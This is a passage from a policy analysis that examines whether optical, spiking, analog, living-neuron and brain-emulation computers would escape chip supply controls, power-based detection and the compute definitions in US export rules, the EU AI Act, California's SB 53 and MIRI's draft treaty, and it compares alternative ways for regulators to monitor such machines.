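Advanced packaging is another bottleneck for today's accelerators, alongside foundries, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining a processor to its memory stacks, has no alternative at a similar scale or yield. Replacing the GPU with another digital chip doesn't avoid these suppliers. For example, OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, CoWoS and the newest high-bandwidth memory, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) in *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

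The table compares Jalapeño with devices from the earlier sections. The last column is a rough count of companies that run a suitable manufacturing process, though most of them have never made such a device.

| Device and status | Process node and foundry | Special materials | Memory and packaging | Supporting digital chips | Capable producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, digital accelerator; samples now, volume in 2027 | 3 nm, TSMC | None | High-bandwidth memory, CoWoS | Server processor | One at scale |
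| Loihi 2, spiking; research systems | Intel 4, Intel | None | Memory on the chip | Server processor | Three |
| SpiNNaker2, spiking; small-volume sales | 22 nm, GlobalFoundries | None | Memory on the chip and ordinary DRAM | Processors on the chip | Six or more |
| Peking University's matrix solver, resistive memory; laboratory prototype | 40 nm | Thin oxide films | The arrays are the memory | Controller and ordinary computer | Several |
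| Lightmatter's processor, optical; prototype | 90 nm for optics, 12 nm for electronics | Laser materials | Ordinary memory; optics and electronics share a package | 50 billion transistors in the package | A few |
| CHIPX's optical chips; pilot line | No named node; CHIPX | Lithium niobate | No memory on the chip | Separate electronic chips | A few |
| CL1, living neurons; small-volume sales | No advanced node needed | Stem cells, nutrients | Cells on an electrode chip | Computer in the unit | One seller, many laboratories |
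| Brain emulation; no human model yet | As for GPUs | A preserved brain | High-bandwidth memory | Accelerators | As for GPUs |

Some unconventional designs need advanced factories. Loihi 2 is made on Intel 4, a process that relies on EUV, so a country without EUV machines would find the chip about as hard to copy as a GPU. SpiNNaker2 is much easier to make because it uses a 22-nanometre process, and companies in several countries, including China, have processes at or near that size.

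None of the unconventional machines is in volume production for AI. The large optical business is in links between ordinary chips. In 2025, Huawei had 98.4% of China's market for one important kind of link, and Lightelligence had 1.4%. Caixin Global (2026) reports that no other company had sold this kind of link on a large scale.

### Is EUV necessary?

EUV machines print features a few tens of nanometres apart. An optical channel in a silicon chip is usually about 500 nanometres wide, because a much narrower one would let the light leak out. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print such channels and can also handle the Peking University solver's 40-nanometre process.

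*Controlling Light*, an analysis from about 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the president of Sintone, a Beijing company, for the claim that China can make photonic chips without EUV lithography. Sintone was then planning a production line, but CSIS could not establish whether the line existed.

The claim is correct, but it also applies to some very good GPUs. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which developers used to train many leading models, on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. A country without EUV machines can therefore already make useful digital accelerators if it has good DUV machines and enough memory. An optical chip would change the situation only if it outperformed a digital chip from the same factory.

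Lightelligence's chief executive, Yichen Shen, said in 2020 that optics would let 28-nanometre electronics match 7-nanometre chips. The company's later Hummingbird product used 28-nanometre chips from TSMC, with optical links between them. According to CSIS, Lightelligence claimed better speed and efficiency than competitors but did not publish the figures. SMIC, China's leading foundry, reportedly made Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip on a 180-nanometre process, which is decades old. ACCEL's developers claimed it was 3,000 times as fast as a leading GPU and 4 million times as energy-efficient, but only on certain image-recognition tasks.

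Lightmatter's processor allows a fairer comparison because it runs existing neural networks. It has 50 billion transistors and about a fifteenth of an H100's total processing performance. Matching one H100 by that measure would take about fifteen processors, with about 750 billion transistors in total, over nine times the H100's 80 billion. At present, optics increase the amount of digital silicon a machine needs, although some of that silicon can be made with an older process. Lightmatter's electronics use a 12-nanometre process, and US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making logic chips below 14 to 16 nanometres.

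A Chinese start-up, Prinano, says it can do without DUV as well. In June 2026 it announced that it had made photonic wafers at about a tenth of the usual cost using nanoimprint, which presses a pattern into a soft layer like a stamp. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* notes that optical chips suit this method because they repeat simple shapes, while advanced processors tolerate far fewer defects and need much more exact alignment. Prinano has not disclosed volumes, yields or customers. Even if the process works well, only the optical half of the computer could be made without lithography machines.

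### China's photonics programme

China has a motive and a policy for developing optical chips. Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, argued in 2023 that photonics would let the country "change lanes and overtake" the United States. The five-year plan then in force called for national laboratories in photonics and other fields. CSIS also mentions that an optics specialist spoke at a February 2023 Politburo session on scientific self-reliance, but calls this highly circumstantial evidence because no account of the talk appeared. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, states more directly in *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* that Beijing has invested in alternative chip materials and designs since the late 2010s, partly to get around restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines.

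The best-known result is a pilot line in Wuxi run by CHIPX, a photonics centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It makes chips from thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that switches light very quickly but breaks easily. The line opened in September 2024 and can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. China also has its own source of the crystal, a company in Shandong that was already mass-producing six- to eight-inch lithium niobate in 2024 and planned to make 250,000 wafers a year within three years, according to TrendForce's *China’s First Photonic Chip Pilot Line Launched* (2024).

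CHIPX's line could make at most roughly 600,000 cores a year. That assumes lithium niobate cores could be as compact as Lightmatter's, of which at most 50 fit on a six-inch wafer, and that every core worked. Lightmatter's processor uses four cores, so this would be enough for 150,000 processors, with a combined rating of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is very little compared with the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world, but far more than the sixteen H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. CHIPX would still have to get 150,000 sets of electronics elsewhere.

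In practice the line is much further from producing AI computers. MERICS calls it "still a research line", although its capacity exceeds that of similar lines in Europe. CHIPX and a partner company have announced a photonic chip with thousandfold gains over leading GPUs. However, The Quantum Insider's *China’s New Photonic Quantum Chip Promises 1,000-Fold Gains for Complex Computing Tasks* (2025) cautions that the gains depend heavily on the task and that the chip's stability and error behaviour remain uncertain.

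The photonic computing laboratory that opened in Shanghai in June 2026 is another sign of official support. It will study chip designs, optical components, ways to combine optics with silicon, and algorithms, according to Jiang. City officials said they had coordinated funding from several science programmes. But The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026) reports a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run largely on domestic chips by 2028. Most of those chips would have to be conventional, since no optical processor is ready for that role. China seems to be treating photonics as a long-term hedge while it spends far more on digital hardware.

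### What still comes from controlled suppliers

The CHIPX line depends on foreign machines. Its director, Jin Xianmin, said it "currently uses top-tier international equipment", according to The Quantum Insider's *China Ramps Up Photonic Chip Production With Eye on AI* (2025). He added that CHIPX could gradually switch to domestic or refurbished tools, and that some Chinese teams can already maintain the current tools. Exporting countries could therefore slow construction of more lines, but would have much less power over the existing one.

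Digital chips are a more lasting dependency. An optical or resistive-memory processor needs converters, control circuits and memory, and developers still train nearly all the networks it runs on GPUs. To run a large language model, an optical machine has to fetch weights from memory about as fast as a GPU does, which probably means buying high-bandwidth memory from one of its three main makers. A resistive-memory machine could avoid that purchase by keeping the weights in its own arrays. Resistive memory therefore looks like the more plausible way to run a copied model while avoiding controlled suppliers, though the largest such chips so far hold only tens of millions of weights.

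Optical machines also have a bottleneck in indium phosphide. Most lasers in optical communications use it because silicon emits light very poorly. China has restricted exports of the material since February 2025. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) reports shortages, delayed licences and soaring prices, and says indium phosphide has no substitute in photonics. An American-led export ban could not use this bottleneck against China, but a treaty between the United States and China could make use of it because China would be one of the governments enforcing the treaty.

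Computers built from living neurons depend least on controlled suppliers. Their electrodes are coarse enough for an old factory to make, and laboratories everywhere buy stem cells and nutrients for medical research. An ordinary computer can encode and decode the signals.

Even for conventional chips, the strength of future controls is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a conflict in US policy between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts an outcome between the two.

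### Power and heat

A machine made without controlled suppliers might still reveal itself by its electricity use. The optical chips from Xidian University perform 1.39 trillion operations per joule in their linear steps, and an H100 has almost the same peak efficiency at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (1.39 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^13 joules, or about 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

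For a brain-like machine, the calculation divides Carlsmith's central estimate for Open Philanthropy, 10^15 operations per second, by the brain's 20 watts. This gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, so the same run takes about 0.6 GWh. The table spreads each run's energy evenly over a year and adds a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft.

| Training total | Energy at 1.39 × 10^12 per joule | Average power | Energy at 5 × 10^13 per joule | Average power |
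|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 20 GWh | 2.3 megawatts | 0.6 GWh | 63 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 0.2 GWh | 23 kilowatts | 0.006 GWh | 0.6 kilowatts |

No existing machine has the brain-like efficiency in the table, and nobody knows how to build one that does.

Both columns also leave out servers, cooling and the time chips spend waiting for data. The earlier estimate for H100s, which included all of these except cooling, was about 10 megawatts for a 10^26 run. The same overheads would raise the brain-like machine's 63 kilowatts to nearly 300.

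Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a computer that uses less power needs less cooling equipment. A site that draws only a few megawatts is harder to recognise in a satellite picture than a large data centre because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, hospitals and hotels have similar equipment. Inspectors would probably need other evidence as well. Infrared images can help, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and so can the records of companies that supply data centres. A machine drawing 63 kilowatts, about as much as one fast charger for electric cars, would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

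Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less compute, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden sites. They expect supply-chain tracking to remain more effective. They rely on one published analysis to judge how small a site satellites can find, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

The 10^24 row shows why a strict treaty has to rely on tracking chips. A run of that size on H100s would already use too little power to stand out, so a brain-like machine would hardly make detection harder. Such a machine would matter more to a regime that covers only runs of 10^26 or above and relies on detecting them from outside.

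Ordinary chips may also reach the brain-like figure, which is 36 times the H100's efficiency. That would take under eleven years at the 40% annual improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), or about eight at the 60% rate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Counting from the H100's release in 2022, they would reach it between 2030 and 2033. Jalapeño performs about 1.9 × 10^13 operations per joule, but on 4-bit numbers. Weighting operations by bit length, as the export-control formula does, makes it about 3.4 times as efficient as an H100, close to what a 40% annual rate would give over four years. Oversight that depends on power and heat will therefore weaken even if every alternative to the GPU fails.

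### From the laboratory to volume production

New computing hardware has taken from a few years to several decades to reach volume production. A Toshiba engineer presented flash memory in 1984, and Intel was selling it by 1988. The inventor Stanford Ovshinsky described the switching effect behind phase-change memory in 1968, but manufacturers first shipped these chips in quantity around 2010. Researchers were printing patterns with light similar to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) by the mid-1980s, and chipmakers began using EUV for mass production in 2019.

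Flash spread quickly because existing factories could make it and existing computers could use it. Phase-change memory had to compete with flash, which kept getting cheaper, and EUV needed light sources and mirrors that nobody had built before. Optical and resistive-memory processors share some of flash's manufacturing advantages, but they do not fit existing computers and software nearly as well.

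Progress in photonics has been slow so far. Jin began working on photonic chips in 2010 and on lithium niobate in 2018, and described the pilot line as the result of nearly 15 years of effort. Lightelligence, the maker of PACE, was founded in 2017 and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April 2026, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence debuts in Hong Kong as optoelectronic computing gains traction*. When it listed, the company had not built an optical processor that could replace a GPU.

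GPUs had an easier start because sales to gamers had paid for their mass production before AI researchers needed them. Optical links could help optical computing in a similar way. Companies that sell links are already paying for better lasers, factories and packaging, which designers of optical processors could later use.

Software also favours Nvidia, because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing tools for its chips. CSIS points out that an optical computer would need new operating systems and applications. AI is weakening Nvidia's advantage, at least for digital chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company, with help from its own models, got three open-weight models that were not in the original plan running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written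 code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's software advantage may be finished. If so, a company with better hardware would no longer have to wait years for programmers to adopt it.

Investment is harder to redirect. A data-centre owner can earn money from a GPU as soon as it arrives, whereas an unproven processor may never work well enough. Even OpenAI, which has its own fast chip, Jalapeño, says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and others. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

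### How much AI-aided design shortens the wait

Designing a custom chip normally takes 18 to 24 months, and AI is cutting that to less than a year, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field. OpenAI says the Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues put it at about 16 months because they count from mid-2024, when the team was hired.

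AI deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", and Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. The most specific gains OpenAI has reported are reductions in area of 8% for one type of arithmetic circuit and 10% for another.

Jalapeño will take longer to manufacture and test than it took to design. It taped out in November 2025. OpenAI expects to have a limited number of systems running by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production they forecast for 2027 to come late in the year. Going from tape-out to volume production would therefore take about two years, even on a process that TSMC had already mastered. If the design phase would normally have taken 18 to 24 months, finishing it in nine months cut about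 a year from a project of nearly four years.

Design time could fall much further. Architect Labs, a start-up, says its AI system designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two human architects. Redwood can run models with billions of parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. It currently runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its reported advantage over a small Nvidia computer is a projection for a manufactured version. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, plans to make a set of seven AI design agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

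These tools mainly help people design digital chips. That could widen the supply gap even without unconventional hardware, because a country limited to older factories could quickly design accelerators suited to them. Unconventional machines may benefit less at first, because optical and analog processors have far fewer past designs for an AI to learn from. Huxiu identifies past designs and engineering experience as the main barrier to entry, since chip companies keep most of them private.

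AI could make up for this by running many simulations and experiments, if laboratories can build test chips quickly enough. Jin says making and testing one quantum photonic chip used to take up to a year, and that CHIPX now iterates every week. Weekly iteration might considerably shorten the search for a good optical design, though CHIPX would still have to raise yields, move to larger wafers and find electronics for every chip. Faster design helps biological computing least, because it does not make neurons mature sooner.

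## Which machines existing definitions cover

A government may control the factory that makes an unusual chip but have no rule that applies to the chip itself. American export controls, the AI laws of Europe and California, and MIRI's draft treaties all define the hardware or computation they regulate. Some of these definitions cover machines that others leave out, and some cover a machine by name but provide no useful way to measure it.

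### The American rule for AI chips

The main American text is the *Commerce Control List*, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security identifies goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. The list's entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers integrated circuits that have "digital processing units" and exceed certain performance limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), or 2 × peak trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually include the factor of two already, so an H100 advertised at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, so its TPP stays about the same.

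The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon like fins and are standard in advanced processes. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19. The density limits cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine.

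| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a (stricter controls) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a (stricter controls) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

It is less clear how the entry applies to analog and optical chips. The Bureau's notes list "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the circuits covered, but the entry requires digital processing units, a term it does not define. On a narrow reading, the notes refer only to digital versions of these chips. A broader reading is also plausible, because nearly every analog or optical processor has some digital circuits, and the formula adds up the performance of "all processing units" on the chip. One digital unit might therefore bring the whole chip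 under the entry, including its analog arithmetic. The text does not settle the question, but an exporter can ask the Bureau to classify a particular product.

Even on the broad reading, someone has to assign a bit length to an electric current. EnCharge's planned EN100 would just reach the lower limit of 1,600 if its operations count as 8-bit, but not if they count as 6-bit. The choice makes no practical difference for this chip, because EnCharge is not aiming it at data centres, but it could matter for a larger one.

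The density measure has a similar problem because it includes only chip area with non-planar transistors. Lightmatter's processor combines 90-nanometre optics with 12-nanometre electronics, so the formula would count the multiplications done by light but leave out the area of the optics. A chip with no non-planar transistors has no area to divide by, and the entry has no instructions for that case.

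The formula has a more basic flaw for spiking chips, because it uses a chip's speed on dense matrices and gives no credit for skipping zeros. Skipping silent units is a spiking chip's main advantage. Withholding that credit is sensible for GPUs, since sellers often advertise speeds that only some workloads can reach. If each synaptic operation counts as one multiply-accumulate, an Intel Loihi 2 chip has a TPP of about 5.

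### How officials check a chip's performance

A chip's TPP is hard to check from outside. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that customers may misstate what their chips can do. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design, and a design file doesn't clearly show performance. Another company might also package the chip into a more powerful product.

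The Bureau therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can check more easily. A foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or has non-planar transistors. The rule let foundries overcome this presumption in several ways, such as with a statement from an approved designer or evidence that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A further rule in November 2026 narrowed these options, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

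Process node and transistor count are the easiest things for inspectors to check, and they are reasonable proxies for the computing power of a digital chip. But inspectors can learn little from them about a memory array or an optical mesh, where other components do the multiplying and TPP is hardest to define.

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Its other main changes concern destinations and the repeal of an earlier rule, not how to calculate performance. Export controls don't always ban the chips they cover. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review case by case the sale to China of some chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's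 H200.

### The old entry for neural and optical computers

Another entry on the American list, 4A004, covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" by name. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States has had this entry since the 1990s, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised it, along with 49 others, to match changes Wassenaar members agreed to in 2017.

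Under the entry's technical notes, a neural computer is a device designed or modified to imitate one or more neurons. It is distinguished by hardware that can change the strength and number of connections between its parts in response to earlier data. An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices".

A spiking chip that learns while in use, such as Loihi 2, fits the first definition well because it is designed to imitate neurons and can adjust its own connections. SpiNNaker2 is harder to classify because its processors simulate neurons in software, while the definition refers to a hardware capability. IBM's NorthPole probably falls outside, since it borrows only an architectural idea from the brain and its weights stay fixed while it runs.

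The optical definition seems to describe a machine whose logic gates pass light directly to one another. Lightmatter's processor multiplies with light, but electronics handle the results before the next step. A lawyer could argue that the interferometers or other optical parts of such a machine are directly coupled, but a part that only multiplies is not obviously a "logic element".

Entry 4A004 also covers "systolic array computers", but it probably does not cover Google's TPUs, which fall under 3A090. Engineers use the term for grids of processors that pass data to their neighbours, and TPUs are built around such grids. The legal definition, however, requires that users be able to control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates, which TPU users cannot do.

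The entry has no performance threshold, so a neural computer with a hundred neurons needs the same national-security licence as one with a billion, except for some small shipments. Related entries cover specially designed software and the know-how to develop, produce or use these computers. Kashif and colleagues warned that export controls based on compute thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips entirely. For chips that learn in hardware, that warning is right about 3A090 but probably not about American export controls as a whole.

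Debates about AI oversight rarely mention 4A004, probably for several reasons. The current debate grew out of the performance limits of October 2022, which target chips that companies buy in large numbers. Few companies sell neural or optical computers, so officials have had little occasion to test the definitions. The entry is also only an export control, so it does not require a company to report a machine it builds and uses domestically. China, where Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey, is not a Wassenaar member.

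A control without a threshold continues to apply as hardware becomes more efficient, but it doesn't help officials decide which machines are dangerous. If spiking chips became common in hearing aids and cameras, governments would probably have to add a threshold or stop enforcing the entry strictly.

### What counts as an operation

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its training threshold in floating-point operations, which it defines as mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers. Computers store such a number as a whole number and an exponent, as in 3 × 10^8. Read literally, the definition excludes integer arithmetic and multiplication done with electric currents or light.

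California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", as Executive Order 14110 did, so it covers chips that calculate with 4- or 8-bit integers. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025 that counted "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The bill's original wording would have been easier to apply to analog machines, though it did not specify how to count their operations.

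The EU's narrow definition does less harm because its compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results, number of parameters and number of users. It can estimate training compute from cost, time or energy use, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to change them. A very capable model trained on an analog machine could therefore come under European rules sooner than Californian ones, even though California's definition of an operation is broader.

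The most detailed American definition was in entry 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in January 2025 to control the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It required developers to count the mathematical operations in every step of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The Bureau never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

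The entry's worked example uses six operations per parameter for each training example. This method counts the operations the algorithm requires, regardless of what the hardware physically does, so a memory array that performs all of a layer's multiplications at once would get the same total as a GPU. That closes much of the measurement gap for analog and optical machines that train ordinary networks. The method is less useful for a chip that learns by local rules, because the number of steps then depends on which units fire, and it provides no count for living neurons.

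The definition also dealt with models that learn from other models. If more than a tenth of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single AI model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model was also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. The definition had no comparable provision for an emulated person's education.

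The compute total for a converted model depends on whether it includes the original model's training. The Chinese team behind SpikingBrain used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to turn Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B into a spiking model. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications, so its total would be more than 100 times the compute used for the conversion alone. Both figures are far below California's threshold, but for a larger model, including the original training could determine whether the total crosses it.

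### MIRI's definitions

MIRI's leaders have also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same main limits as the agreement by Scher and colleagues: 10^24 FLOP for training and 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. It adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Article I bans countries from developing artificial superintelligence "by any means", so the ban applies whatever hardware they use.

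The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so enforcement depends on narrower definitions. One defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based methods or "other search/learning methods". This covers local learning rules, evolutionary search and equilibrium propagation, and would cover fitting a brain emulation to recorded activity.

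The treaty might cover even more, because running an emulation whose synapses change as it learns is arguably a training run. If so, an emulation that tracks individual neurons could reach the treaty's training limit within two weeks of simulated time. A treaty body would have to decide whether this closes a loophole or is an accident of wording before anyone could lawfully run an emulation.

The draft counts both the operations a machine performs in whatever format it uses and the equivalent number of 16-bit floating-point operations, then uses the higher result. Low-precision arithmetic therefore never reduces the total. The word "equivalent" also gives inspectors a basis for rating machines that do no floating-point arithmetic, but the draft has no conversion method, so ratings of a spiking machine such as Intel's Hala Point vary widely.

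The definition of hardware is much narrower than the definition of training. AI chips are a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are integrated circuits made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. The category includes GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, and may include chips designed for other purposes but adaptable to AI. Peking University's 40-nanometre memory arrays would not qualify, however well they ran AI models.

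For digital chips, 28 nanometres is a cautious limit, since it includes processes much older than those used for leading accelerators. For analog and optical devices, the process node is a poor guide to performance. The draft defines a networked cluster as a group of "chips", without specifying AI chips, so inspectors might argue that older chips count towards the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. However, the monitoring duties that follow refer to AI chips.

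The treaty's emergency powers do not clearly solve this problem. They cover the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research, but do not list the definition of an AI chip. The Director-General could propose a new definition, but inspectors would need the change quickly if a new kind of machine appeared.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the definitions to seven machines. The spiking chip is Loihi 2, the optical processor is Lightmatter's, and the cultured neurons are those in a CL1. The EU and California columns show whether training operations on each machine would count towards the legal total. The last two columns use the book's draft treaty.

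| Machine | US entry 3A090 | US entry 4A004 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Treaty: AI chip | Treaty: training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Covered: named in the notes and above the limits | Not covered: no user control of individual gates | Covered: floating-point | Covered: floating-point | Covered: named | Covered |
| NorthPole | Not covered: TPP about 1,670, but density only about 2 | Not covered: does not change its own weights | Not covered: mostly integers | Covered: integers count | Covered: 12 nm | Covered, if anyone trained on it |
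| Spiking chip | Not covered: TPP about 5 | Covered: learns in hardware | Not covered: integer additions | Covered: integers count | Covered: finer than 28 nm | Covered: "other" learning methods |
| Analog memory array | Unclear: "in-memory" but not digital | Unclear: weights can change, but usually under outside control | Not covered: currents are not floating-point numbers | Unclear: digital inputs, analog arithmetic | Covered at 12 nm, not covered at 40 nm | Covered: any method that optimises parameters |
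| Optical processor | Not covered: TPP about 1,050 | Unclear: light multiplies, electronics do the rest | Unclear: digital numbers share an exponent, but light multiplies them | Unclear: same reason | Unclear: 12 nm electronics, 90 nm optics | Covered: any method that optimises parameters |
| Cultured neurons | Not covered: cells are not digital units | Unclear: they change connections, but do not "imitate" neurons | Not covered: no floating-point arithmetic | Not covered: no countable arithmetic | Not covered: cells are not circuits | Unclear: learning may not be a "computational process" |
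| Brain emulation on GPUs | Covered: ordinary GPUs | Not covered: only the software imitates neurons | Unclear: fitting may not count as training | Unclear: same reason | Covered: ordinary GPUs | Covered for fitting; a person's education does not count |

Only the TPU and the GPUs that run the emulation are clearly covered by existing definitions and also easy to measure as hardware. Total training compute is still a poor guide to what the emulation can do.

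Whether the training laws cover spiking chips makes little practical difference. California's law would count their integer additions, but even Hala Point would need thousands of years at its rated speed to reach 10^26 operations.

NorthPole falls outside the American limits for good reason, since a single chip is much weaker than an H100. Its TPP and density are easy to calculate. A full rack would exceed the treaty's cluster limit, but the American limits apply to each integrated circuit, so adding chips to a rack does not change whether they are covered.

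The definitions in the table leave out cultured neurons more completely than any other type of machine, but this gap is currently the least important because the cultures can do so little. Rewriting export law would be hard to justify for a system that learns to find food on a small grid. Optical and analog processors deserve attention sooner because companies are building larger ones and could run existing AI models on them.

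### Older measures and the quantum entry

One measure on the American list has become obsolete for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* includes "adjusted peak performance", which counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. This suited scientific supercomputers, but an AI chip that computes only with 8-bit numbers scores zero. The Bureau added TPP for AI chips without removing the older measure.

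Another old entry covers processors that can perform a 1,024-point Fourier transform in less than a millisecond. This test doesn't require counting operations, so it works for both optical and digital chips, even if they use different numbers of multiplications. But the fixed time limit became useless as hardware improved, and an ordinary phone can now beat it easily. The entry carries only light controls.

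The list's more recent entry for quantum computers uses measures specific to those machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security set limits that combine the number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with the error rate of a standard operation on two of them. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered if its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. With 500 to 699 qubits, the maximum error rate is 4 in 1,000, and with 2,000 or more, a machine is covered whatever its error rate. The entry does not cover quantum annealers, which work differently.

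Governments can write specific controls before a technology is widely useful, as long as engineers broadly agree on what makes a machine powerful. More qubits and fewer errors generally make a quantum computer more capable. Spiking chips have no equivalent measures, because the neuron counts their makers advertise can greatly overstate how many neurons the chips hold in practice.

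## What could be monitored instead of chips and operations

Without an agreed measure of computing power for spiking chips, optical processors or living neurons, a regulator may have to monitor something other than a chip's rated speed. The table compares six options, which a regulator could combine.

| What to monitor | What the rule would cover | What it would miss | Harmless activity it would catch | How to check |
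|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tasks | Machines that match a set number of GPUs on standard AI jobs | Machines that owners hide or deliberately run badly | Fast machines for science or ordinary AI services | Inspectors run the jobs |
| Energy and facilities | Sites that use more than a set amount of power for computing | Efficient or scattered machines | Climate modelling, film rendering, cryptocurrency mining | Utility records, satellite and heat images |
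| A revised list | Named technologies | Anything not yet listed | Small devices and basic research that use a listed technology | Licences, declarations, inspections |
| Capabilities | Systems that pass a test of dangerous or general ability | Secret systems, and abilities that tests fail to reveal | Capable systems with safe uses, such as finding bugs to fix them | Independent testers |
| Organisations | Developers that spend more than a set amount on AI | Small groups and secret state projects | Routine work at large companies | Audited accounts, resident evaluators |
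| Research and researchers | Work that could lead to superintelligence or defeat inspection | Small hidden teams | Parts of neuroscience, optics and chip design | Interviews, employment records, whistleblowers |

### Timing machines on standard jobs

An inspector could rate an unfamiliar machine by timing it on a standard job, such as training a specified small language model until its error falls to a set level. If an H100 takes 100 hours and the machine takes five, the machine counts as 20 H100-equivalents, whatever its design. The computer industry already times digital accelerators this way with a set of tests called MLPerf, and NeuroBench compares neuromorphic chips on common tasks.

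None of the legal definitions in the previous section uses such a rating, but a rating could supply the conversion method that MIRI's draft agreement lacks. Larsen and Dean address a simpler version of the problem in their plan for slowing AI development. Companies would log the hours they use on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and auditors would weight the hours by type of chip before adding them up.

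A machine's rating can depend heavily on the job. Lightelligence's PACE reportedly solved one puzzle much faster than a GPU, although its throughput is a tiny fraction of an H100's. A regulator would need several jobs that resemble training and running dangerous AI, and should probably use the highest rating. Even that rating could understate what the machine can do, because an owner who wanted a low rating could run it badly. Inspectors could get around this by buying a commercial chip and tuning it themselves, but they could not buy a one-off laboratory machine. A culture of neurons could not train a language model, so its rating would be zero even if it learned well in its own way.

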